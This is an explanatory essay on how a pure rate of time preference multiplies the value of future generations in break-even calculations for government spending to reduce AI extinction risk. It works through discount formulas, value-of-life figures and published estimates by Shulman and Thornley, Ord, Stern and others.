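# Pure time preference as a multiplier on the present generation in break-even estimates for AI risk

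## What pure time preference is, and how a break-even probability is calculated

A pure rate of time preference, written here as δ (delta), is the yearly percentage by which welfare loses weight only because it comes later. Economists use one when they add up a policy's effects over many years. The rate matters greatly to the case for preventing human extinction, because much of what extinction would destroy lies far in the future, but it makes little difference to the case for a bridge or a vaccination campaign, whose effects mostly fall within a few decades.

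Advanced artificial intelligence is one possible cause of such a catastrophe. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, 2025) cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent probability to AI causing human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. Governments can spend money to lower that probability, for instance on research into making AI systems do what their developers intend. Whether a given sum is worth spending depends on how much it lowers the risk and how much a catastrophe would cost.

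How much a given amount of spending would reduce the probability of catastrophe is very hard to estimate, so it helps to calculate the smallest reduction that would justify the cost. This is called the break-even probability. A higher rate of pure time preference (δ) lowers the value placed on the future, so the same spending must reduce the probability of catastrophe by more to break even.

### Three reasons to count the future for less

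Suppose one person lives a year of good life now, and another person, equally healthy and well off, is certain to live such a year a century from now, so that the two years differ only in their dates. The rate of pure time preference, δ, determines how much the later year counts relative to the earlier one. The later year is multiplied by the discount factor e^(−δt), where t is the number of years between them. If δ is zero, the two years count the same. If δ is 1 percent, the later year counts for 37 percent of the earlier one, because e^(−0.01 × 100) is 0.37. It counts for 90 percent if δ is 0.1 percent, and for 5 percent if δ is 3 percent.

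In *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord defines pure time preference as the discount that remains after accounting for people growing richer, the chance that a later benefit fails to arrive, and the chance that society has ceased to exist by then. Ord writes that philosophers almost uniformly set this rate at zero, while economists by default use a higher one, such as 1 percent a year.

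Wealth is a separate matter. Suppose the benefit is a hundred dollars and no longer a year of life. If people a century from now are much richer, a hundred dollars will do less for them than it does for us, and that is a reason to discount the money even with δ at zero. Economists measure the effect with a number called the elasticity of marginal utility, η (eta). When η is 1, a person with twice the income gets half as much welfare from an extra dollar. Consumption that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years, so over that time the welfare from an extra dollar halves, which is a fall of about 2 percent a year. More generally it falls by η times the growth rate. Adding δ gives the yearly rate at which to discount money or goods, known as the Ramsey rule after the economist Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*,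 write it in this form:

consumption discount rate = δ + η × growth

HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, uses a δ of 0.5 percent, an η of 1 and expected growth of 2 percent in *Discounting* (2026), its guidance for officials who appraise public projects. The rule therefore gives 2.5 percent a year, of which only a fifth is pure time preference.

Officials who followed the guidance then added 1 percentage point for "catastrophic risk", which brought the total to 3.5 percent. Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, economists commissioned by the Treasury to examine its rate, point out in their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) that this extra point mixes existential risk (the chance that the future never comes) with individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities". They would keep the point but redefine it as a premium for projects whose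 benefits rise and fall with the economy.

So that 1 percent should not be read as an official estimate of the extinction hazard, the yearly probability that humanity ends. A hazard of 1 percent a year would mean a 63 percent chance of extinction within a century. The two are easy to confuse because a constant extinction hazard shrinks the expected value of the future by the same formula as δ. But spending on AI safety can lower the hazard, and it cannot change how much weight a later year of life deserves. A single discount rate that combines the two hides the size of the hazard, which the spending is meant to reduce.

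Official discount rates can also change while δ stays the same. In November 2026 the British government lowered its headline rate from 3.5 to 3 percent after a review by Freeman and Groom, the University of York (2026) reported. The two economists had recommended leaving δ at 0.5 percent. Their lower total rate came mostly from a new allowance for rare economic disasters and slower expected growth.

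The wealth term mostly drops out for extinction, because people lose years of life, and an extra year of life is not worth less when incomes are higher. HM Treasury made this argument for health in its February guidance, which told officials to discount effects on health and life at 1.5 percent, leaving out the 2 percentage points for wealth. Freeman and Groom would get much the same result by giving health a monetary value that rises with income and discounting it at the ordinary rate. Applying a full consumption discount rate to the welfare of later generations counts their lives for less because they are richer.

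The same guidance shows how to isolate the effect of δ. For projects that run beyond 50 years, officials had to do the calculation twice, once with the normal rates and once without pure time preference, and report the difference as the wealth transfer that pure time preference causes. Freeman and Groom advise against the second calculation. They want a single best rate, with the undiscounted benefits listed year by year so that people can debate fairness separately.

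### The break-even formula

Let C be the cost of a programme and V the value that a catastrophe would destroy, both in dollars. If the programme lowers the probability of catastrophe from p₀ to p₁, the expected loss falls by (p₀ − p₁) × V. The programme is worth its cost when that amount exceeds C, which means when the reduction exceeds

break-even probability = C / V

Suppose a flood would do a billion dollars of damage to a town, and repairs to the levee cost a million. To break even, the repairs have to lower the probability of a flood by 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points, whether from 20 percent to 19.9 percent or from 2 percent to 1.9 percent.

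The break-even calculation depends on how much a programme would reduce the risk. Arguments about AI tend to be about the size of the risk, which only limits how much a programme could remove. A 1 percent risk that a cheap measure would halve can justify a good deal of spending, while a 10 percent risk that no programme can lower justifies no spending on programmes.

Expressing V in dollars requires a money value for lives. Government agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If the average person would pay $1,000 to lower that risk by 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 such people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Researchers estimate what people would pay by asking them, or by looking at what they spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets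 and how much extra employers must pay for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on the wage evidence.

The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* used 9.6 million dollars, with 2015 as the base year. By 2021 the department's main figure was 11.8 million, with a range from about 7 million to 16.5 million. These are prices for small risks. Hardly anyone would accept 10 million dollars in exchange for certain death, and the method does not assume otherwise.

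### A case that counts only people now living

Shulman and Thornley argue that reducing catastrophic risk is worthwhile even if we give no weight to later generations. They consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than 400 billion dollars. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

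With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American's chance of dying in a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion is at least 5 in 9. Lowering the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

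Shulman and Thornley then test their conclusion under unfavorable timing. They assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and that the whole benefit arrives ten years later, and they discount at 7 percent a year, the highest rate they find in federal instructions to agencies. Dividing the benefit of 1.27 trillion dollars by 1.07¹⁰ gives 646 billion dollars, which is still well above the cost.

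If reducing risk by 0.1 points is worth 646 billion dollars, a programme that costs 400 billion dollars breaks even when it reduces risk by 0.1 × 400/646, or about 0.06 points. Some of the people whom the programme would save in 2035 have not been born yet. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80 percent of the American life-years saved belong to people already alive in 2025. Counting only those life-years lowers the benefit to 517 billion dollars, which still exceeds the programme's cost, and raises the break-even to about 0.08 points.

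The programme passes if it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a figure that rests on judgement. The chapter supports it by imagining a very large set of worlds that match everything we know about our own, and asking whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. It finds this plausible, calls it a low bar, and considers 0.5 points a better estimate, but concedes that a full defence would take more space than a chapter allows. A sceptic who thinks the true effect is 0.05 points can accept every other step and still reject the programme. The break-even probability does not depend on this judgement, so the sceptic can compare their own estimate of the effect with it.

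Shulman and Thornley use Ord's risk estimates for the coming century of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is spread evenly. At that level, the programme breaks even if it removes about a thirtieth of the decade's risk. If the decade's risk were 0.1 percent, the programme would need to remove more than half of it.

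Shulman and Thornley itemise costs of 319.6 billion dollars, most of it for biosecurity and at most 10 billion for AI safety and governance. They don't separately estimate what the AI spending would achieve. Using their values for lives and timing, 10 billion dollars of AI spending breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000.

How firm is the figure of 0.06 points? The table varies the inputs and keeps the cost at 400 billion dollars.

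| Value placed on life | Yearly discount rate | Worth of a 0.1 point reduction | Break-even, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million dollars per life | 7% | 646 billion dollars | 0.062 |
| The same, counting only people alive in 2025 | 7% | 517 billion dollars | 0.077 |
| 7 million dollars per life | 3% | 945 billion dollars | 0.042 |
| 7 million dollars per life | 1.5% | 1.09 trillion dollars | 0.037 |
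| 11.8 million dollars per life | 3% | 1.61 trillion dollars | 0.025 |
| 100,000 dollars per year of healthy life | 7% | 412 billion dollars | 0.097 |

The rate of 1.5 percent is the one Freeman and Groom recommend for projects that protect society against disasters, with pandemic preparedness as an example, because such projects pay off just when people most need the help. Going from 7 percent down to 1.5 does not even halve the break-even, since the benefit is only ten years away. (The 7 percent is in any case far from a pure rate of time preference. Agencies justify it partly by what the money could earn elsewhere.)

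The last row is less favourable to the programme. American health researchers often use a threshold of 50,000 dollars per year of healthy life to judge medical treatments. Shulman and Thornley argue that this threshold has no principled basis and that inflation and growth since the mid-1990s would already have raised it above 100,000 dollars. The programme barely passes at 100,000 dollars, but at 50,000 dollars the break-even doubles to about 0.19 points, and the programme passes only on Shulman and Thornley's more hopeful estimate of 0.5. When only people now living are counted, the value placed on a life can matter more than the discount rate.

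Several omissions, by contrast, understate the benefits. The calculation leaves out catastrophes that kill fewer than 5 billion people, which the same measures would also make less likely, and it leaves out everyone who is not American. Shulman and Thornley's example is a measure that costs a trillion dollars and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their conservative figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but could be well worth paying for if a group of countries shared the bill.

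### A simpler example: 100 billion dollars against extinction

A simpler case makes it easier to see what later generations add. Suppose the United States spends 100 billion dollars now to reduce an immediate risk of human extinction from AI. Extinction kills everybody, so the factor of 5 in 9 no longer applies. The cost and benefit come at the same time, so the present generation's share needs no discounting. Let the value of a statistical life be 10 million dollars, a round number close to the Department of Transportation's.

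With 330 million Americans, the value at stake is 330 million × $10 million, or $3.3 quadrillion. Dividing $100 billion by $3.3 quadrillion gives a break-even of about 1 in 33,000, or 0.003 percentage points.

The calculation relies on what people would pay for small reductions in risk, so no one has to pay the full 3.3 quadrillion dollars, which is roughly a hundred times what the United States produces in a year. A hundred billion dollars is about 303 dollars for each American. Someone who values small reductions in risk at 10 million dollars per life would pay 303 dollars to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 33,000. People make the same kind of trade when they buy a safer car.

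This break-even is about twenty times smaller than Shulman and Thornley's 0.06 percentage points, partly because the programme costs a quarter as much. The rest of the difference comes from a higher value per life, the assumption that extinction kills everyone, and the absence of a ten-year wait. The break-even is about 1 in 23,000 if a life is valued at 7 million dollars, and about 1 in 54,000 at 16.5 million. Whether 100 billion dollars could buy a reduction of that size depends on AI research and regulation, not on the discount rate.

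The calculation so far does not use δ, because what people will pay for their own safety already reflects how they value their remaining years, including any impatience they feel about them. δ matters once the calculation also counts the people who would live after them. If the welfare of those later people, discounted to the present, is worth as much as that of everyone now living, the stake doubles and the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 66,000. In general, if the present and all future generations together are worth M times the present generation, the break-even probability is 1 in (33,000 × M), where M depends on δ.

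## From a yearly rate to a number of present generations

M is the value of the whole future divided by the value of the present generation. To calculate it, we add up the value of the future in years, then divide by the years that belong to the present generation. For simplicity, we assume that the population's size and its total welfare per year stay constant.

### An endless future is worth 1/δ years

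Adding up the discount factors e^(−δt) over all future time gives

∫₀^∞ e^(−δt) dt = 1/δ

The same result follows without calculus. The endless stream has some value W today. A year from now, the remaining stream will be just as long, so it will be worth W then, which is W × e^(−δ) now. The coming year is worth (1 − e^(−δ))/δ, slightly less than one full year because its later months are discounted slightly. W is the sum of these two amounts, and solving for W gives 1/δ. Similarly, a deposit of 100 dollars at 1 percent interest pays a dollar a year forever.

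The endless future is worth 1,000 years at full weight when δ is 0.1 percent, 100 years when it is 1 percent, and 33 years when it is 3 percent. Charles Jones (2023) uses this formula in *The A.I. Dilemma* for a population with constant welfare, but writes the rate as ρ. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024), a summary of Jones's paper for non-economists, describes 1/δ as a factor that scales up the current year's welfare to account for the future. The factor is 20 at 5 percent.

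At a rate of 1 percent a year, an endless future is worth only 100 years because later years count for less and less. Half of that value comes from the first 69 years, and everything after year 500 adds only 0.67 years (e^(−5) × 100). Ord notes that, at this rate, damages that begin in 500 years and then last a billion years are less bad than one year of the same damages today.

At 1 or 3 percent, therefore, it hardly matters whether humanity lasts forever. Ending the stream after 500 years would lower its value at 1 percent from 100 years to 99.3. At 0.1 percent, the same cut would remove 61 percent of the value, and humanity would have to survive for about 3,000 years to provide 95 percent of the full 1,000 years.

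### Why the sum has no limit at a zero rate

If δ is zero, every year counts in full, so the total value grows for as long as the years continue. The formula 1/δ also grows without limit as δ approaches zero.

Economists have known about this difficulty since Ramsey's work on saving in 1928. Partha Dasgupta describes it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019). A planner who wants to maximise the undiscounted sum of welfare may find that the sum doesn't exist. Ramsey refused to discount. Instead, he assumed that welfare has an upper bound, which he called Bliss, and measured how far each possible path falls short of it. If a path approaches Bliss quickly enough, its shortfalls add up to a finite number, and the planner can pick the path with the smallest total.

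Ramsey's device helps compare one prosperous path with another. It can't assign extinction a finite loss, because after extinction the shortfall stays at its full size forever. It also assumes a constant population. Tjalling Koopmans, in a paper for the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, found no way to give everyone equal weight if the population grows without end, and suggested that an open-ended future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

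Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), point out that, without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, while any future that ends in extinction has finite value. With an infinite V, the break-even probability C/V is zero, so any reduction in risk, however small, would justify any finite cost. The formula also could not rank programmes, since one that lowers the risk by 10 percentage points and one that lowers it by a millionth of a point would both have infinite expected value.

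A fixed end date makes the answer finite again, but the answer then depends entirely on the date. If δ is zero and humanity has a million years ahead of it, the future is worth a million years. If it has ten million, the future is worth ten times as much. Dasgupta gives one reason economists prefer an open horizon: a planner who stops counting at some year has to decide what to leave for people who may still be alive then, and can't decide that without valuing the years beyond.

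### Grouping the years into generations

The present generation is the welfare of the population over the next 30 years. Discounted to today, it is worth

(1 − e^(−30δ))/δ years

which comes to 29.6 years at 0.1 percent, 25.9 at 1 percent and 19.8 at 3 percent. The 30 years after that contain just as much welfare, but all of it comes 30 years later, so they are worth e^(−30δ) times as much. The next 30 years are worth e^(−30δ) times as much again, and so on. Writing q for e^(−30δ) and counting the present generation as 1, the whole future is worth

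M = 1 + q + q² + q³ + …

Everything after the first term is the series itself multiplied by q, so M = 1 + qM. Solving for M gives

M = 1/(1 − e^(−30δ))

At 1 percent, q is 0.74, so each generation counts for 74 percent as much as the one before it, and the series 1 + 0.74 + 0.55 + 0.41 + 0.30 + ... adds up to about 3.9. At 3 percent, q is 0.41, and the series 1 + 0.41 + 0.17 + 0.07 + ... adds up to about 1.7. At 0.1 percent, q is 0.97, and the total is about 33.8.

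M includes the present generation, so the later generations together are worth M − 1. At 3 percent, all the people who live more than 30 years from now are together worth about 0.7 times as much as the present generation, however many centuries they continue. At 1 percent they are worth 2.9 times as much, and at 0.1 percent almost 33 times.

These figures assume that population and welfare stay constant, that humanity faces no other threats and so lasts forever if it avoids the AI catastrophe, and that both the catastrophe and the programme that prevents it take effect at once. Jones makes much the same assumptions in the simplest version of his model, where people face all the risk immediately and the survivors' consumption stays constant forever. He notes that steady population growth would offset part of the discount rate. A delay before the catastrophe would also change the figures, because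 some of the present generation's years would then be safe even without the programme.

M is lower when there are extinction risks that the programme doesn't reduce, because a constant extinction hazard works like an addition to δ. A hazard of 0.1 percent a year from such risks cuts M from 33.8 to 17.2 if δ is 0.1 percent, but only from 1.69 to 1.65 if δ is 3 percent.

A fifth assumption is ethical. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, observes that economists normally add up discounted welfare for a population whose size they take as given. Extinction changes that size, and using the same sum to compare futures with different numbers of people means accepting total utilitarianism, the view that an additional good life makes the world better in proportion to its welfare. People who reject that view may give less weight, or none, to lives that would never begin.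 Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets the question aside by counting only the interests of people who already exist. M is then 1 at every value of δ, because there are no later generations to add.

### Does the length of a generation matter?

Thirty years is a conventional length for a generation, but genetic evidence puts the average age at which people have had children slightly lower. Parents of different ages pass on different mixes of new mutations, and Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023), in *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, used this to estimate how old parents were in the past. They fitted the relationship to 1,247 sets of Icelandic parents and children, then applied it to about 25 million genetic variants whose ages other researchers had estimated. They estimated an average generation of 26.9 years, ranging from 24.9 to 29.8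 years at different times.

With a generation of 25 years instead of 30, M is 40.5 at 0.1 percent, 4.5 at 1 percent and 1.9 at 3 percent. The future is worth the same number of years as before, but M is higher because it is that number divided by the value of the present generation, which is now smaller.

Neither length describes a fixed set of people. The next 30 years include the early lives of children not yet born and leave out the later decades of children alive today. An alternative is to compare the whole future with the remaining lives of everyone alive now. In a stationary population where everyone lives to exactly 80, there are equally many people of every age, from newborns with 80 years left to 79-year-olds with one, so the average person has 40 years left. This is close to the real average. Bostrom also uses 40 years, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median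 age is a little over 30.

Those remaining years lie in the future, so they need discounting as well. A person with r years left has (1 − e^(−δr))/δ discounted years. Averaging over all ages from 0 to 80 and dividing the result into 1/δ gives

M = 1/(1 − (1 − e^(−80δ))/(80δ))

At a pure time preference of 0.1 percent a year, the average person's remaining life is worth 39.0 years and M is about 25.7. At 1 percent, it is worth 31.2 years and M is about 3.2. At 3 percent, it is worth 20.7 years and M is about 1.6.

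The choice of unit matters most at the lowest rate, where M ranges from 25.7 to 40.5, compared with 1.6 to 1.9 at 3 percent. Changing the rate affects M much more than changing the unit does.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) leaves later generations out of its main calculation but also tries adding one as large as the current population. Jones values each member of that generation at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, since a newborn has a whole life ahead. This triples the value at stake, so in effect M is 3. M is also 3 when δ is about 1.35 percent with 30-year generations, or about 1.1 percent if the unit is the remaining lives of people now alive. Jones's single extra generation, which he calls a quite limited degree of altruism, is therefore worth somewhat less than the endless series of generations discounted at 1 percent.

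### A shortcut that gives impossible answers

The remaining lives of the people now living have to be discounted too. Dividing 1/δ by 40 without that discounting gives values of M that look reasonable at low rates, 25 at 0.1 percent and 2.5 at 1 percent, but at 3 percent it gives 0.83. M can't be below 1, because the whole future includes the lives of the people now living, and later generations can only add to its value.

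The shortcut is wrong because it discounts the future but not the present generation's years. At 3 percent, a year of life 30 years from now counts as 0.41 of a year in the total of 33 but as a full year in the 40. The shortcut gives a result below 1 when δ exceeds 2.5 percent. The error is harder to notice at lower rates. At 1 percent, the shortcut gives 2.5, while consistent discounting gives 3.2.

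The error can enter through money values. Jones values a year of life at about 250,000 dollars by spreading 10 million dollars over the 40 years a 40-year-old might still live. He uses the figure only to compare the value of a year of life with a year's consumption, and the discount rate cancels out of his result. But if someone multiplied the 250,000 dollars by the 33 years that an endless future is worth when discounted at 3 percent, the whole future would come to 8.3 million dollars per person, less than the 10 million for the present person's life alone.

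The US Department of Health and Human Services avoids this problem in its own analyses. Aaron Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, starts with a 40-year-old who can expect 40.7 more years. At 3 percent, those years have a present value of 23.1. Dividing the department's value of a statistical life, $14.1 million, by 23.1 gives $611,000 for a year of life. Dividing by 40.7 would have given about $346,000. The department uses 3 percent as a general rate for policy analysis, not as an estimate of δ, but the arithmetic is the same. With 23.1 as the divisor, the endless future at 3 percent is worth 33.3/23.1, or 1.4 times the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so the ratio is above 1.

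### The break-even probabilities

In the example of 100 billion dollars spent against an immediate risk of extinction, the break-even probability is 1 in (33,000 × M). The table uses 30-year generations for the last column and shows the other units for comparison.

| Whose welfare counts, and at what δ | Whole future, in years at full weight | M, 30-year generations | M, 25-year generations | M, remaining lives of people now alive | Inconsistent shortcut: years ÷ 40 | Break-even probability |
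|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living people only | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 in 33,000 |
| All generations, 3% | 33 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.83 | 1 in 56,000 |
| All generations, 1% | 100 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1 in 127,000 |
| All generations, 0.1% | 1,000 | 33.8 | 40.5 | 25.7 | 25 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| All generations for a million years, 0% | 1,000,000 | 33,333 | 40,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1 in 1.1 billion |

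(The shortcut does no harm in the bottom row, because without discounting there is nothing to be inconsistent about.)

A programme that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 passes in every row. One that lowers it by 1 in 100,000 passes at 1 percent or less, but fails at 3 percent and if only living people count. One that lowers it by 1 in 10 million passes only in the bottom row.

If we use the same multipliers to include later generations, lowering the risk by 1 in 33,000 justifies spending about 169 billion dollars at a yearly pure time preference rate of 3 percent, 386 billion at 1 percent and 3.4 trillion at 0.1 percent.

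Every row uses a price of 10 million dollars per life. That price covers all of a person's remaining years, so it fits the remaining-lives column better than the 30-year column. Using the remaining-lives column would change the break-evens to about 1 in 53,000 at 3 percent, 1 in 106,000 at 1 percent and 1 in 850,000 at 0.1 percent. These differences are small enough to ignore, because nobody can estimate the effect of a safety programme to within a factor of two.

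The value of a life is less certain than the table suggests. For 2026, Kearsley gives the department's low estimate as 6.6 million dollars and its high estimate as 21.5 million, a ratio of 3.3. This is a larger difference than lowering the rate from 3 percent to 1 percent makes to M, which grows by a factor of 2.3, but a smaller one than lowering it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, which increases M almost ninefold.

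### How strongly M responds to the rate

Raising δ from 0.1 to 3 percent cuts the value of the whole future thirtyfold, from 1,000 discounted years to 33. M falls only about twentyfold, from 33.8 to 1.7, because the higher rate also reduces the value of the present generation, from 29.6 discounted years to 19.8.

Economists measure this kind of response with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. Differentiating M = 1/(1 − e^(−30δ)) with respect to δ, then multiplying by δ/M, gives

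elasticity of M = −30δ/(e^(30δ) − 1)

The elasticity of M with respect to δ is about −0.99 when δ is 0.1 percent a year, −0.86 at 1 percent and −0.62 at 3 percent. At 1 percent, for example, raising δ by a hundredth, to 1.01 percent, lowers M by about 0.86 percent. Since the break-even probability is inversely proportional to M, it rises by about the same percentage.

At low rates M is therefore almost inversely proportional to δ, and halving the rate nearly doubles M. At higher rates the present generation makes up more of the total, and it always counts as exactly 1, so M responds less. A handy approximation is

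M ≈ 1/(30δ) + ½

which gives 33.8 at 0.1 percent and 3.8 at 1 percent. It is slightly too low at 3 percent, where it gives 1.6.

Disputes about δ are usually over percentage points, and the contrast is much sharper when changes are measured that way. Raising δ by a tenth of a percentage point, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, cuts M almost in half, from 33.8 to 17.2. Raising it by the same amount from 3 to 3.1 percent lowers M by 2 percent. Rounding 3.1 percent to 3 therefore changes M very little, but someone who thinks the right rate is "about zero" has to say whether that means 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent or exactly zero. At 0.01 percent, M is about 334 and the break-even probability is 1 in 11 million.

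The error from setting δ too low is also limited, because M approaches 1 as δ rises and never goes below it. At 10 percent a year, M is already down to 1.05. Someone who used 3 percent and later decides the rate should have been higher can raise the break-even probability from 1 in 56,000 to at most 1 in 33,000, the figure for living people only. The error from setting δ too high has no such limit. A δ of 0.0001 percent a year gives an endless future the same value as a million undiscounted years, and a rate a tenth as high makes it worth ten times as much.

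## A rate of 0.1 percent: about 34 present generations

The best-known use of a 0.1 percent rate is in the *Stern Review*, Nicholas Stern's 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change. Stern used the rate to allow for the chance that humanity dies out before future welfare arrives, not because he thought welfare matters less when it comes later. The figure therefore combines an ethical judgement, that δ should be zero or close to it, with a guess about extinction.

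### The case for counting every year equally

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) asked in *The Methods of Ethics* how much a utilitarian should care about posterity when its interests conflict with those of living people. He answered that, from a universal point of view, "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". He thought we may give less weight to later benefits only because we are less sure how our actions will affect later people and whether those people will exist.

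The conclusion depends on taking the universal point of view, which favours nobody. Someone who thinks we are allowed to put our own children or contemporaries first can decline to take that view.

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination, which explains the practice more than it argues against it. His model assumes a community that lasts forever and never loses its savings to war or earthquake, so it leaves out the uncertainty that Sidgwick allowed for. In his illustration of the zero rate, a family with an income of 500 pounds a year ought to save about 300 of it, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. He also worked out the case of a positive rate, with an example in which welfare loses half its weight every hundred years. At that rate, M is about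 5.

Derek Parfit gave a fuller argument in 1983. He wrote that a difference in timing is morally neutral in itself. Because distance in time only roughly correlates with things that matter, such as how likely an effect is, he concluded that we should drop the discount rate and take account of those things directly. He also pointed out that at a familiar rate of 5 percent, an effect on people's welfare next year counts for more than a thousand times as much as the same effect in 200 years.

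Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, discusses another argument, from the philosopher John Broome. If people living just before Caesar's wars had discounted all later deaths, they would have judged the World Wars less bad than Caesar's because the World Wars were so far off. This seems absurd to us, and the Romans could have foreseen that it would. Over 2,000 years, a δ of 1 percent reduces the weight of a death to two billionths, while a δ of 0.1 percent reduces it to about a seventh. A defender of 0.1 percent as a pure preference still has to explain why a later death should count about a seventh as much as an earlier one.

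All these arguments support a rate of exactly zero. But with δ at zero, an endless future has no finite value, so Stern made the sum finite by allowing for the possibility that the future will end.

### Extinction as a discount rate

A constant extinction hazard of r a year adds to δ, because humanity's chance of surviving for t years, e^(−rt), multiplies the discount factor. With δ at zero and r at 0.1 percent, M is 33.8, the same as with a δ of 0.1 percent and no extinction risk. William Nordhaus and other economists criticised Stern's discounting as too low, but Stern meant the 0.1 percent as an extinction hazard, not a time preference. Mintz-Woo reports that the figure implies a probability of extinction of roughly 10 percent by 2100. (Over a full century, it comes to 9.5 percent.)

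Mintz-Woo sets two conditions for treating a hazard this way. The event must come from outside the model, with a probability that the policy can't affect, and once it has happened, the rest of the future must be equally good or bad whichever policy we chose. An asteroid that wiped out humanity in 2080 would meet both conditions for a carbon tax, because the tax would not have made the asteroid any less likely and no one would be left for the climate to affect. The asteroid therefore cancels out when we compare having the tax with not having it, and only the futures in which humanity survives can make one option better than the other. Discounting by the probability of survival has the same effect.

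Other events can meet these conditions too. Mintz-Woo's sample rate for climate policy starts from Stern's 0.1 percent. It adds 0.01 percentage points for the chance that humanity leaves Earth and another 0.01 for the chance that people stay but live in a way climate policy doesn't affect, such as under domes. The total is 0.12 percent, which gives an M of about 28. Mintz-Woo calls these values tentative.

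For spending on AI safety, the risk from AI fails the first condition and has to be removed from the discount rate. The allowance for leaving Earth is also doubtful, since a hostile AI might be able to reach settlers on Mars.

Broome objects that a discount rate hides the probabilities, and that it would be clearer to list the possible futures and weight each by how likely it is. Mintz-Woo agrees that both methods give the same answer, but prefers the discount rate because it spares the analyst from putting a value on human extinction. That is convenient in climate economics, but it doesn't help in calculating a break-even probability for AI, which requires knowing the value that extinction would destroy.

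### Counting the same risk twice

The 0.1 percent rate often appears where δ belongs, so it is easy to mistake it for a pure time preference and then add an extinction hazard on top. Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, which includes disasters that humanity survives in a permanently ruined state. If all of that risk were extinction and the same risk recurred every century, the hazard would be about 0.18 percent a year.

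Someone who agrees with Stern about ethics and with Ord about risk should replace 0.1 percent with 0.18 percent, which gives an M of 18.8. Mistakenly adding the two rates gives 0.28 percent and an M of about 12. In the example of 100 billion dollars spent against an immediate AI risk, this moves the break-even probability from 1 in 620,000 to about 1 in 410,000. The sum is correct only for someone who has a pure time preference of 0.1 percent and counts Ord's risk in addition to it.

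Using Ord's one in six also counts AI risk twice, because that figure includes a 10 percent risk from AI. The break-even formula already covers this risk when it calculates how much the programme would have to reduce it, so M should reflect only the dangers that remain if the AI catastrophe doesn't happen. Excluding AI leaves a risk of about 7.4 percent a century, or 0.08 percent a year. With a pure time preference of 0.1 percent, M is then about 19 instead of 12.

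### Most of the value lies centuries away

At 0.1 percent a year, the next hundred years account for less than 10 percent of the value of an endless future. Half of the value comes more than about 690 years from now. If we knew that humanity would last only another century, M would be 3.2 instead of 34.

An extinction hazard lowers M much more at this rate than at higher rates. A permanent hazard of one in six per century lowers M from 34 to about 12 when δ is 0.1 percent, but only from 3.86 to 3.35 when δ is 1 percent and from 1.69 to 1.63 when δ is 3 percent.

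At 0.1 percent, M therefore depends on risks that nobody can estimate well. Mintz-Woo quotes Dasgupta's warning that we should not believe any model that explicitly includes risk when it looks 100 to 200 years ahead, because we don't know the probabilities. This is a small problem for the many climate models that stop in 2100. Mintz-Woo tentatively suggests extending the same rate beyond 2100. That extrapolation is minor for a climate model, but at 0.1 percent it determines more than 90 percent of the value of preventing extinction.

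### If the risk stays high

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think extinction is likely should value its prevention less than they usually do. His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value and the same risk of extinction. The expected future is then worth four centuries like ours if the risk is 20 percent per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 percent.

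In Thorstad's model, a programme that halves the risk in this century and leaves later risks unchanged is worth half a century of human life, whether it lowers the risk from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1. When the risk is higher, the programme removes more of it, but the future it saves is shorter, and these effects cancel exactly.

Break-even probabilities are measured in percentage points, and each percentage point of prevention is worth less when the permanent risk is high. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth half a century of human life when the risk is 2 percent per century, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20 percent.

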